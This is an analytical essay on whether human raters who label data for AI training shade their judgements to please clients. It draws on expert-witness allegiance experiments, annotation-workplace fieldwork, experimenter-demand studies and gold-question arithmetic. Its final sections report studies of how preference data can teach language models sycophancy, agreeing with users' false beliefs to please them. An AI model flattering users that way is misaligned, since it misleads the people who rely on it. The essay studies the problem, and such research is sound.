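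The remaining effect comes from the experts' belief that they worked for one side, which may have influenced them in several ways. The lawyer's pep talk may have persuaded some that his side was right. Others may have felt part of a team, or hoped for more work from what they took to be a large case. Both sides paid the same amount, so the experiment shows the effect of who was paying but doesn't show how much more experts would shade their reports for higher pay. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, did change how pollution auditors were paid.

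Most of the experts appear not to have noticed their own bias. In Murrie and Boccaccini's follow-up surveys, experts knew about allegiance in general but often had a "blind spot" about their own. When the researchers sent participants their scores, public-sector experts thought private practitioners would be more vulnerable, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed experienced ones. These responses fit unconscious alignment with the payer better than calculated flattery, but they don't prove the bias was unconscious, since an expert who had deliberately pleased the lawyer would be unlikely to say so.

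If the experts aligned with their side unconsciously, their behaviour less clearly fits the definition of shading. An expert who leaned towards the prosecution because she hoped to please its lawyer was shading, even if she never noticed the hope. An expert who was convinced by the pep talk was giving her sincere judgement, like the reviewer in Buenos Aires who decided that the client had been right all along. Both experts' scores would look the same, but keeping them secret from the lawyer would help only with the first expert.

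Unlike the worker in Prendergast's model, the experts had no target to match. The lawyer did not suggest a score or pay by results, and the experts knew only which direction would suit him. A developer that stopped scoring raters for agreement could therefore still get labels biased toward what it hoped to find, if the raters knew what that was.

The experiment had no group working for a neutral party, so the three points are the difference between the two sides' scores. Each side may have shifted its scores by half that amount, or one side may have shifted by all of it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every participant gave biased scores, and quotes Murrie as stressing that most people in the field try to be objective.

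### Courtrooms and later experiments

The gap may be wider in real cases. Short describes an earlier study in which Murrie and colleagues (2008) collected PCL-R scores from 23 sexual violence trials in Texas. The prosecution's experts gave higher scores than the defence's, with an effect size of 1.03, somewhat above the range in the experiment. Real experts spend longer with the lawyers who hire them and may see different information, and lawyers can choose experts who are likely to favour their side. But with only 23 trials, the difference between 1.03 and 0.85 could easily be due to chance.

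Experts also choose their clients. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed American forensic psychologists about death penalty cases and analysed 206 complete replies. Short reports that 68% would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, 20% refused all such work, and 9% would work only for the defence. Psychologists who supported the death penalty less were more likely to turn down the prosecution. Some of the partisanship in real trials therefore probably exists before any expert is hired. A data company could have a similar problem if raters who dislike a client's instructions leave the project and only those who agree with the instructions stay.

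An expert can also favour a side without changing the score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey in which Chevalier and colleagues asked evaluators how they reported Static-99R results. Evaluators who usually worked for the defence preferred to give five-year reoffending rates and to stress how uncertain the score was, while those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred ten-year rates and comparisons with high-risk offenders. Each choice can be defended, but they give the court different impressions of the danger. The author of an AI safety report can likewise choose which failure rate to put first.

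Attempts to reproduce the effect with other tasks have had mixed results. McAuliff and Arter (2016) randomly assigned 25 experts to the prosecution or the defence and asked them to assess a police interview with a child. Prosecution experts made a larger share of statements favourable to the prosecution than defence experts did, with an effect size of 0.84. With so few experts, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.7. Experts favoured their own side mainly when the evidence was not blatantly flawed.

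Short found something similar when 82 participants judged how coercive a police interrogation was. Some read only the transcript, while others also read material from the prosecution or the defence and tended to side with the party that supplied it. The material included emails between the lawyer and an expert, so its arguments may have persuaded people who felt no loyalty to that party. In a second experiment, with 38 participants, telling people about an expert witness's duty did not reduce the bias. With only about 19 people in each group, though, the experiment could have reliably detected only a very large reduction.

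In the most recent test, a German study titled *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to act as experts in a case of alleged child sexual abuse. Each participant read a summary of a phone call and a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer, or the court. All participants then read the same ambiguous file and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the allegation was to be genuine. Half of them also used a structured method for comparing explanations, which made no significant difference.

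| Who had hired the participant | Average rating, usual method | Average rating, structured method |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged victim's lawyer | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Court | 24.2 | 31.6 |
| Defence | 21.5 | 19.0 |

Participants' ratings did not differ significantly by who had hired them (p = 0.060, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large 6% of the time). The difference in which evidence they chose was barely significant (p = 0.047). Otzipka and Volbert scored the facts that each participant called most compelling from −1 (all favoured the defence) to +1 (all favoured the alleged victim). Participants hired by the defence scored 0.19 lower than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer.

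Both results lie very close to the conventional threshold of 5%, so it would be a mistake to read them as one failure and one success. The defence's experts gave ratings six to eight points lower than the experts for the victim's lawyer did. That is an effect size of about 0.4, near the top of the range for the Static-99R in the American experiment. Otzipka and Volbert had planned for at least 206 participants but could not find enough with the necessary knowledge, so their study could easily have missed an effect of this size. German experts must also rule out other explanations before they accept an allegation, which kept ratings low in every group and left little room for the defence's experts to go lower.

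Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same defence and prosecution letters. Sauerland and colleagues found allegiance, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not. In all of these studies, a letter took the place of a real client. Otzipka and Volbert's participants knew they were in a study and received course credit or a voucher worth a few euros. The American experts believed that a real lawyer had hired them and that real offenders might be locked up because of their scores. This may be why the American effect was larger, but nobody seems to have repeated that deception, and Boccaccini doubts that forensic experts would ever believe the team again. The best evidence for allegiance therefore comes largely from one experiment with about a hundred people.

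### Which findings carry over to online raters

Courtesy is probably an anonymous rater's least important motive for shading her judgements. She types them and never meets the engineers whose model she is criticising, and *Straight Talk* suggests that people are franker when they type. Courtesy could still matter for a tester who discusses her findings with the development team every week.

The managers in Read's study had more reason to hope for promotion than someone paid by the task does. Raters may still have more modest hopes, such as being kept on, moved to better-paid projects or made reviewers. Fear applies to raters more directly. The employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed worried about their reputation with people they saw every day, whereas a platform can drop a rater without a conversation. A rater therefore has less to lose socially, though perhaps more financially,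 and may have no colleague who can tell her whether disagreeing is dangerous. No study of office workers shows whether these differences, taken together, make raters more or less likely to shade their reports.

Unconscious alignment with the payer seems the most likely to carry over to AI raters, because so little contact produced it. Fifteen minutes with a lawyer was enough to shift the scores of trained professionals who had an ethical duty to be impartial and a detailed scoring manual. Most raters have neither a professional code nor that much training. The larger effect on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R also suggests that people favour the payer more when a task leaves more to judgement, and a question such as "which reply is more helpful?" leaves a great deal to judgement. This inference rests on only two instruments, which also differ in other ways.

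The client's wishes would probably sway raters most on close calls. McAuliff and Arter found less allegiance when the evidence was obviously bad, and in the American experiment some experts scored a fourth offender so low in psychopathy that the two sides had less room to differ. So a rater is unlikely to mark a plainly dangerous reply as better just because the client likes its tone. But when two replies are nearly equal, a slight bias is enough to reverse the label.

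Every expert in these experiments had learned from a lawyer or a letter what the client wanted. A rater who doesn't know whether the client prefers warm or blunt replies cannot favour either to please the client, even if she wants to.

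## Where raters learn what the client wants

Clients seldom tell raters what they hope to hear as openly as the lawyer told the expert witnesses. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that data workers often don't know whom they are labelling for or what the labels are for. In Sofia, Miceli and colleagues interviewed an annotator who picked the team for a project on damaged cars and checked its work every day. He didn't know what product the client was making and hadn't asked, because the instructions contained all he needed. People in his position have to infer the client's wishes from how the client and vendor run the job, including which answers pass the hiring test, which ones reviewers correct and which ones might lose them their place.

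### The hiring test

OpenAI's choice of labellers for InstructGPT is the best-documented case. Ouyang and colleagues judged candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged texts that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political ones, and ranked several responses to the same prompt. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, looking for 75% agreement on each. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, looking for a 6. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers treated the thresholds as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results.

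75% agreement is a high standard for judgments of taste. The researchers on the earlier summarising project agreed with one another slightly less often than that. If ranking InstructGPT's responses was about as hard, a typical researcher from that project would have just missed the standard set for contractors.

A contractor who already shares the researchers' taste can please them with sincere ratings, so hiring her doesn't cause shading. Under Coyne's extension model, she is the right person to hire. But a candidate who needs the work can also pass the screening by guessing what the researchers would say. If she does, she learns before her first day that she gets paid for matching them.

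Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their model suited only the people they had selected. They hired a second group from the same vendors, gave it no screening test and kept its labels out of training. This group also greatly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the older model OpenAI had built it from. Its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened labellers. So the screening evidently didn't determine which model labellers preferred. But the gap between these two models was very wide, with labellers preferring the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so screening could still have affected closer comparisons.

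In another check, the researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group they had not been trained on, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had. This is good evidence that the models had learned preferences common to all the labellers, rather than a few people's quirks. But the check can't reveal a bias that all five groups shared, such as a lean towards what OpenAI seemed to like, because that would help the models predict the fifth group's choices too.

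*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) presents this kind of screening as a remedy for the low-quality feedback that can result when labellers don't do what the researchers intended. It also describes researchers selecting the best-performing labellers, for instance those who agree with them most, as "super raters". This makes sense when the researchers' intention is the standard, but a labeller who disagrees for a good reason may get the same low score as one who misread the question.

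Comparable figures for today's models are hard to find, and Anthropic's statements about its data workers don't include a pass mark. The workforce has also changed since 2022. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), better-paid training work now draws professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A developer that hires a chemist to correct its model's chemistry gains little by choosing the one who agrees most with its staff.

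Some hiring tests don't show applicants what the client wants. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images and video for self-driving cars. They also interviewed ten managers of annotation work in various countries and twelve practitioners who relied on labelled data. The Indian firms wanted applicants with engineering degrees and had them write simple programs, though none of the annotators needed to program in the job.

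### Instructions and examples

Drawing on leaked documents, the news site 404 Media reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several possible replies. One of OpenAI's guides for the contractors describes an excellent reply as helpful and accurate, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

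This guide requires warmth but leaves the contractor to decide how much of it the panicking presenter needs. If the contractor has seen colleagues praised for choosing the gentlest reply, she may guess what the client would choose and go with that.

The leaked documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. A rater who wants to please a client that dislikes flattery will mark down flattering replies, and may even mark down a reply that agrees with the user when the user is right. Raters who shade their ratings to please the client therefore move the model towards whatever they think the client wants, which doesn't always make it more agreeable.

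OpenAI told 404 Media that it filters personal information out of conversations before contractors see them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Raters can also learn what the client wants when instructions change during a project. The InstructGPT researchers revised their instructions as they gave feedback and worked out what they wanted to measure. While labelling training data, contractors had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. This change could reverse which of two replies won, so anyone who worked under both rules would have learned that the better reply was the one that fit what OpenAI wanted at the time.

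The contractors could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. This spares raters from guessing when they are stuck, but an offhand answer about one awkward case may reach everyone at once and lead dozens of people to make the same adjustment. Only 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, but all 19 said that the instructions were clear and that they were glad to have done the work, and 17 thought the pay was fair.

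Other clients threaten in their instructions to ban workers for inaccurate answers or refuse to pay for poor ones. Miceli and Posada (2021, *Wisdom for the Crowd*) found such threats in some of the 210 instruction documents they collected from three platforms used by workers in Venezuela and from an outsourcing company in Argentina. They also interviewed 27 annotators and computer vision practitioners. At the Argentine company, managers encouraged workers to think about what the client might want.

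Most of the documents that asked workers to sort people by race used categories based on American conventions, and the documents for self-driving cars referred to North American signs and animals. A Venezuelan annotator has to imagine how the client would apply such categories because she can't rely on her own sense of them. This makes it hard to distinguish following the instructions from guessing what the client wants on these tasks.

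### Test questions with fixed answers

A rater can't tell gold questions from the other items in her queue. If her score on the gold questions affects her pay or her place on the project, she has reason to answer every item as she thinks whoever wrote the gold answers would. This is harmless when the answer is a matter of fact, such as whether a reply gives the right dose of a medicine. But when the item asks whether a warm or a blunt reply is better, the gold answer may reflect only one person's taste.

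The pass mark partly determines how much a test of this kind encourages conformity. The table below uses invented numbers. Each question has two possible answers, and the three raters match the fixed answer 50%, 75% and 90% of the time.

| Rater | Chance of passing with 16 right out of 20 | Chance of passing with 26 right out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random (50%) | 0.6% | 4% |
| Gives her sincere judgement (75%) | 41% | 95% |
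| Shades towards the expected answer (90%) | 96% | Over 99% |

The short test with the strict pass mark keeps out nearly everyone who clicks at random. But it also fails most raters who honestly disagree with the client a quarter of the time, and such a rater more than doubles her chance of staying if she learns to answer as the client would. The longer test with the lower pass mark still keeps out 96% of random clickers, and a rater who honestly disagrees that often gains almost nothing by changing her answers to match the client's. So a client can check for carelessness without demanding much conformity, although in this example that takes twice as many gold questions.

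### Reviewers' corrections and scores

A rater learns more from a reviewer's corrections than from the instructions, because the corrections concern her own answers and keep coming. At the firms that Wang and colleagues studied, a quality analyst checked the annotators' work before the day ended, and the annotators started the next morning by redoing whatever the analyst had sent back. There was roughly one analyst for every four or five annotators, and analysts examined every attribute in every file. A senior analyst then rechecked a random sample, and the project manager made a last check before delivery. By then about 98% of the labels usually counted as accurate, and some firms demanded zero errors. One annotator said that mistakes affected his superiors' mood.

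That standard may suit a box drawn around a pedestrian, since the pedestrian is either inside the box or not. But InstructGPT's labellers disagreed so often when comparing replies that a vendor could get 98% agreement on chatbot comparisons only if its raters gave up many of their own opinions. None of this fieldwork shows a vendor applying the 98% standard to chatbot replies.

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how corrections affected annotators' performance ratings at two annotation centres in small Indian cities and towns. One of the researchers spent 160 hours at the centres in 2022, observing eight teams and talking with 30 annotators, eight team leads and seven managers. Whenever a checker changed an annotator's answer, the centre recorded the original answer as the annotator's error. These errors determined the annotator's accuracy rate,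 which went into a performance rating from 1 to 4.

This bookkeeping counts every disagreement as the annotator's error, even when the checker is wrong. Suppose both are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently. They will disagree on 18% of the items, and in half of those cases the error recorded against the annotator will be the checker's. If the checker is right 95% of the time, the share is still about a third. The annotator can't avoid such errors by becoming more accurate, but she can by learning to predict the checker.

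Managers also gave each annotator a "goodwill" score based on how compliant she was, whether she took on tasks and helped her teammates, how often she wanted time off and how flexibly she adapted to the work. The study doesn't report that anyone scored lower for disputing a label, but an annotator who regularly argued with her checker probably couldn't count on a high mark for compliance.

### What the checks catch

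Clients have good reasons to check raters' work. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, summarised 404 Media's reporting under a heading that accused OpenAI's trainers of cheating with AI. If a rater hands her comparisons to a chatbot, the developer gets a machine's judgement instead of the human judgement it paid for. Reviewers may also notice carelessness, such as the contradictory scores in the PRISM data.

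Checks also find errors that aren't the rater's fault. An annotator told Wang and colleagues about a labelling tool that pushed boxes out of position shortly before it crashed. Automatic checks couldn't detect the shift, but a quality analyst who knew about the crashes could watch for it. All twelve practitioners Wang and colleagues interviewed ranked the quality and cost of data as their two main concerns. The annotators cared about quality too, and one pointed out that a car trained on wrong data would make wrong predictions.

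The founder of the company in Sofia told Miceli and colleagues that labelling problems come less from laziness than from people understanding a task differently. If two annotators draw the edge of the same dent in different places, a model trained on both learns less precisely where a dent ends. The workers often preferred firm guidance. Several in Buenos Aires found the job easier when the client gave clear instructions and few categories, and tended to feel overwhelmed otherwise.

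These arguments are strong when raters are judging dents. They are weaker when raters are choosing between two decent replies, because the developer may need to know that raters read them differently. Removing the checks wouldn't solve the problem, since Prendergast's model predicts that raters would then have little reason to make an effort. The checks need to distinguish raters who didn't look from those who looked and disagreed, which a reviewer can't do by comparing answers alone.

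### Rejected work and removal

Wang and colleagues describe annotators who labelled the grass beside a road. The client rejected their work because it didn't separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction that the original guidelines didn't mention and that was hard to see in some pictures. One annotator argued that the distinction often didn't matter, because a car would never drive past the fence in front of the grass. His superiors attributed the objection to laziness.

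Rejection takes up the annotator's time even if nobody docks her pay. Reworked images didn't count towards the daily target at these firms, and none of the annotators was paid for extra hours. Targets tended to rise as soon as most people could meet them. One annotator's went from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. She also said that people who missed a target faced no particular penalty, but still had to do the work.

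High targets can also encourage conformity by leaving raters no time to form an opinion. One team that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues visited had measured its own pace at 50 tasks an hour, but its client expected 60 or 70. Miceli and colleagues found that annotators under short deadlines relied more on clear guidelines. A rater with a few seconds left may likewise find it quicker to recall what the reviewer liked last time than to compare two long replies.

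American data workers report similar pressure. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), combines a survey of 160 of them with 15 interviews. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short for accurate work. Of the workers asked about training, 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been trained enough to do.

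The survey also shows how much a rater might lose by falling out of favour. The median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, and 86% of the workers worried about meeting their financial obligations. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. People who already run short of tasks have a strong reason to avoid an answer that might bring them fewer. A union helped to produce the report, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to take part, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

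On the platforms that Miceli and Posada studied, workers who contradicted the instructions risked expulsion. Salaried annotators in India had somewhat more protection, but managers told Wang and colleagues that annotators typically stayed only 12 to 18 months. One annotator said firms hire many people for a project and dismiss them when it ends.

Vendors can lose work too, and they pass that worry on to their annotators. The prospective client that wanted vehicles counted at a petrol station had given the same job to several annotation companies and planned to hire the best. Each annotator's guess about what the client wanted could therefore affect her whole company's chance of getting the work. An intern in Sofia suspected that clients prefer a vendor that doesn't ask too many questions. At one of the Indian centres, the managers paid for quality checks the client hadn't asked for, hoping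 that a good record would persuade the client to pay for more staff.

### When the answers themselves change

Most of this evidence concerns the pressure on annotators. The fieldworkers saw what annotators stood to lose and heard their worries, but did not compare their labels with the ones they would have given if nobody had been checking. The rejected roadside images show a client changing the labels it received, but this wasn't shading, because the client had stated a new rule and the annotators applied it.

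Raters may learn what the client wants in meetings held to settle disagreements. In Sofia, if annotators labelled similar pictures inconsistently, the project manager called them into the office and worked through the task with them. The company's founder described these "alignment meetings" as a way to make the labels uniform. Afterwards, an annotator might change her labels because she understood the rule or because she had learned which answer would keep her from being called in again, and the labels would look the same either way.

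A rater of Google's AI products told the *Guardian* in September 2025 that the more domineering of two raters bullied the other into changing answers. This is direct testimony that labels changed for a reason unrelated to the replies, but it comes from one person and doesn't show how often this happened. The pressure came from a colleague, so the final label may have reflected the colleague's opinion rather than the client's. Still, when raters who disagree have to submit one answer, someone has to give way, and the record may then show that they agreed.

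Conferring can also be useful. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues watched annotators check the bill of an adult who had taken three children through a shop without tills. The children kept grabbing products, which the adult put back. Three or four annotators each followed one person in the video, then worked out together what the family had left with. This would have been hard for one annotator to do alone, and it didn't require any of them to defer to another.

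The same study contains the clearest case of a score affecting the data. An annotator had to decide whether two products matched, but neither she nor her colleagues could tell whether one of the products was a film or a video game. A colleague advised her to skip the task, because managers would call a meeting and lecture the team if its accuracy dropped. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues found that annotators generally had this motive to skip complex or ambiguous tasks.

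Skipping removes the cases on which people disagree, though it adds no false labels. Suppose that an annotator matches her checker on 98% of the clear items and 60% of the unclear ones, and that one item in five is unclear. Her accuracy rate is about 90% if she answers everything and 98% if she skips the unclear items. If she skips them, she looks more accurate and the task looks easier to the client, but the client's model gets no examples from the hardest fifth. Skipping can also be legitimate, since OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

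Vendors may already hold better evidence than any of these researchers collected. The Indian centres logged each answer that a checker overturned, along with the annotator's name. If an annotator had fewer answers overturned as the months passed, she might have been learning the task or learning the checker's habits. A change of checker would help to separate the two. An annotator who had learned the task should keep most of her accuracy under the new checker, while one who had learned the old checker's habits should have more answers overturned again.

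## How much raters change their labels to please

A researcher could measure shading directly by giving two groups of raters the same pairs of chatbot replies, telling one group that the client likes warmth and the other that it likes bluntness, and comparing their labels. No one appears to have published such an experiment with people who label preferences for AI training. The experiment on expert witnesses varied whom the experts thought they were working for, but they met their supposed client and were scoring criminal offenders rather than chatbot replies.

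*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) describes an experiment in which 307 annotators each worked under one of three sets of instructions, half of them with a financial incentive. Clear rules and higher pay improved their performance. But the researchers scored each answer as right or wrong, and they did not vary what annotators thought the client hoped to see.

The closest substitute comes from economists and political scientists, who have long worried that people in their studies try to please them.

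### Experiments on pleasing the researcher

A demand effect occurs when people in a study act as they think the researcher hopes they will. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) measured the effect by deliberately inducing it. In seven online experiments, about 19,000 people each did one of eleven standard tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or pressing keys for pay. About 16,000 of them were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small jobs where clients also buy data labels.

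In the investment task, for example, the researchers told some participants that they expected people who read these instructions to invest more than usual, and told others that they expected less. If people tend to go along with such a hint, and the hint is stronger than anything they would have guessed for themselves, then what they would invest without trying to please lies between what the two groups invested. The gap between the groups is therefore the most that an unspoken wish to please could have distorted the results.

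The gap averaged 0.13 standard deviations (the typical spread of people's choices), and in most tasks it was not statistically significant. The researchers then tried a stronger message, telling participants "You will do us a favor" by choosing more, or less, than they normally would. This widened the average gap to 0.6 standard deviations, with gaps in individual tasks ranging from 0.23 to 1.06.

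Both messages had about the same effect on what participants later said the researchers wanted. So the favour message probably worked better because it made people think their answer mattered to the researchers, not because it made the desired answer clearer. Likewise, a rater who has worked out that the client likes warmth may not change her labels much until she thinks the client cares about them.

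A rough conversion suggests how such effects would change labels, although these tasks did not involve labelling. It assumes that raters' preferences between a warm and a blunt reply follow a bell curve, and that a message favouring warmth shifts every rater by half the measured gap, because the gap compares two opposite messages.

| Raters who would sincerely choose the warm reply | After "we expect" warmth | After "do us a favor" |
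|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 62% |
| 30% | 32% | 41% |
| 10% | 11% | 16% |

On this conversion, a hint about what the client expects would reverse about three labels in a hundred when the replies are evenly matched, and fewer when one is clearly better. An open request would reverse about twelve in a hundred.

Later experiments have mostly found weaker responses. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) made the same request for a favour to American undergraduates and to workers on MTurk and Prolific, another online platform. Responses were small in all three groups. Students without the request offered an average of $6.33 for a lottery ticket with a 90% chance of winning $10, while those asked to go higher than they normally would offered $6.11. The requests never cancelled or reversed an effect that the researchers expected to find, though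 in the larger online groups they could create one where none existed.

*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports no evidence of demand effects among 2,254 people who received explicit cues about what the researchers wanted. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that the potential impact of demand effects is limited.

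### When pleasing the researcher pays

*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested opinions instead of games, so it is somewhat closer to preference labelling. The study repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what result the researchers expected. In one experiment, people read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. The original study had found less support for an attack when the country was a democracy. Telling people the hypothesis did not increase this difference, or the effects in any of the other experiments.

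Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a bonus of 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. Among MTurk workers, the offer increased the effect of democracy by 14 percentage points. In an experiment on attitudes to welfare, it increased the effect by about five points, which was borderline significant. It made no detectable difference among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, or when the results of all the experiments were combined.

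Many participants may not have taken in the hypothesis. In the first two MTurk experiments, stating it outright raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 14 and 19 percentage points. If only those extra people changed their behaviour, and each became 20 points more likely to give the expected answer, the overall share giving that answer would rise by only three or four points, which is easy to miss. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, summarises a similar objection from a critic named Sood.

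It was also harder for participants to please the researchers than it is for a rater to please a client. To confirm a hypothesis about democracies, a participant had to work out what people reading the other version would say and in which direction her own answer should differ. A rater whose client likes warmth only has to pick the warm reply.

### What this implies for raters under review

These experiments make it unlikely that most raters change their labels much out of goodwill. MTurk workers resemble many raters because they work online for clients they never meet and need high approval ratings to qualify for jobs. If a vague sense of what the client would like were enough to overturn people's judgements, telling them outright what was wanted should have had a large effect. The MTurk workers also responded no more strongly than members of a panel representative of the American public,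 who had less experience of such studies and didn't depend on MTurk approval ratings.

But a rater under review could lose more than a reviewer's goodwill. De Quidt and colleagues estimated that people in the key-pressing task valued pleasing the researchers about as much as a 20% rise in their pay per key press, whereas a rater who keeps disagreeing with a reviewer might lose the job. Except for those with the bonus, the demand experiments also left out the central incentive in Prendergast's model, in which the worker earns more by agreeing. When Mummolo and Peterson added a small bonus of this kind, at least the MTurk workers responded to it.

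Raters also have longer to learn what their superiors want. The participants read a sentence or two once, whereas annotators at some firms start each morning by redoing work that a reviewer sent back. This feedback is hard to ignore, so inattention probably does less to protect their labels from bias. But many raters never find out what the client hopes to see, so they can't adjust their labels to match.

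Raters might also shade their labels more because a false label loses them no money directly, whereas someone who gives a stranger more money to please a researcher keeps less. The evidence for this is mixed. Participants in several of the games responded about as much when the money was imaginary as when it was real. But in the key-pressing task, the request for a favour had about 3.5 times as much effect on people who weren't paid for their score as on people who were.

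### What workers said about tagging misogynistic tweets

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, studied MTurk workers doing a real labelling task and concluded that money outweighed most workers' own values. They based this on interviews with nine workers, each lasting about 45 minutes. In the first half, workers discussed their previous crowd work. In the second, they shared their screens and explained how they were deciding which tweets were hate speech against women.

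All nine workers were on MTurk mainly for the money. One said that being subjective was "a big no-no" because many clients refuse to pay on subjective grounds. Another didn't always agree with a client's definition of hate speech but followed the rules, since a worker who ignores them may have the task rejected and get no more work from that client. A third, who had built up some status on the platform, felt able to follow his own judgment.

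Following a client's stated definition is not shading labels to please them. The worker who avoided being subjective comes closer to shading, because he seemed to fear clients whose standards he couldn't know in advance. People's accounts of their own labelling are also hard to rely on. The worker who said she followed the rules also said that she sometimes got into trouble for putting her values first, and that some things were worth the trouble.

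Hettiachchi and colleagues did collect labels, but in a separate study with 109 other workers. Each worker labelled 15 tweets as either "hate speech" or "not hate speech", then sorted 15 more into detailed categories. The researchers compared these answers with experts' answers and gave the workers questionnaires about their politics, personality and attitudes. They didn't vary the pay or what workers believed the client wanted, so the study can't show how much either affected the labels.

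Workers' personal views seem to have influenced their labels despite the pressure to please. In the round with detailed categories, right-leaning workers tagged an average of 68% of tweets as hateful, while left-leaning workers tagged 45%. If all the workers had set aside their own views to match the client, and had the same idea of what the client wanted, their politics should have made little difference.

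Hettiachchi and colleagues found that workers who scored higher on moral integrity, which means acting the same in private as in public, agreed less with the experts (a correlation of −0.55 in the detailed round). The researchers argue that workers had to suppress their own values to agree with the experts. But workers with high integrity scores also tagged more tweets as hateful, which could explain the result more simply. The experts had classed nearly two-thirds of the tweets as harmless, so anyone who tagged freely would disagree with them more often.

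In the first round, the average worker agreed with the experts on about 64% of tweets, the same rate a worker would have reached by tagging nothing. Most workers evidently couldn't tell what the client was looking for, however much they wanted to provide it.

### A taste for agreement needs no boss

Model sycophancy can arise without rater sycophancy, because raters can favour flattering replies without trying to please anyone above them. Suppose a user insists that a false rumour is true, and a rater prefers the reply that goes along with it because it sounds kinder, or because she believes the rumour too. Her label reflects her sincere judgement, so she isn't shading it, but a model trained on it may still learn to flatter its users.

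Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the best-known early measurement of the taste for agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public set of Anthropic's preference labels, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature influenced the human choices:

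P(A ≻ B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight raters seem to give that feature is α. The function σ is the same one that turns scores into choices in the Bradley–Terry model.

No single feature moved the probability of choosing a reply by more than about six percentage points. A feature that moves an even choice from 50% to 56% has a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful replies. In a further test by Sharma and colleagues, people tended to prefer replies that corrected a user's mistake, but they sometimes chose a well-written reply that confirmed it.

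*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests two reasons why raters prefer replies that agree with the user. A rater may like a supportive reply even if she doesn't share the user's belief, or she may share the belief and reward the reply that agrees with her. The paper conjectures that if the second reason matters a good deal, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies.

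More recent measurements point to a small average effect that varies a lot. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI model to grade how far each reply in three public datasets went along with the user's claims. The grader had matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test cases.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Difference, in points |
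|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers answering as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Some of this agreement was deserved, since a reply that confirms a correct claim is usually the better one. When the user's factual claim was correct, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore doubt that a general preference for agreement explains why human feedback teaches flattery. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred replies than in rejected ones across four datasets.

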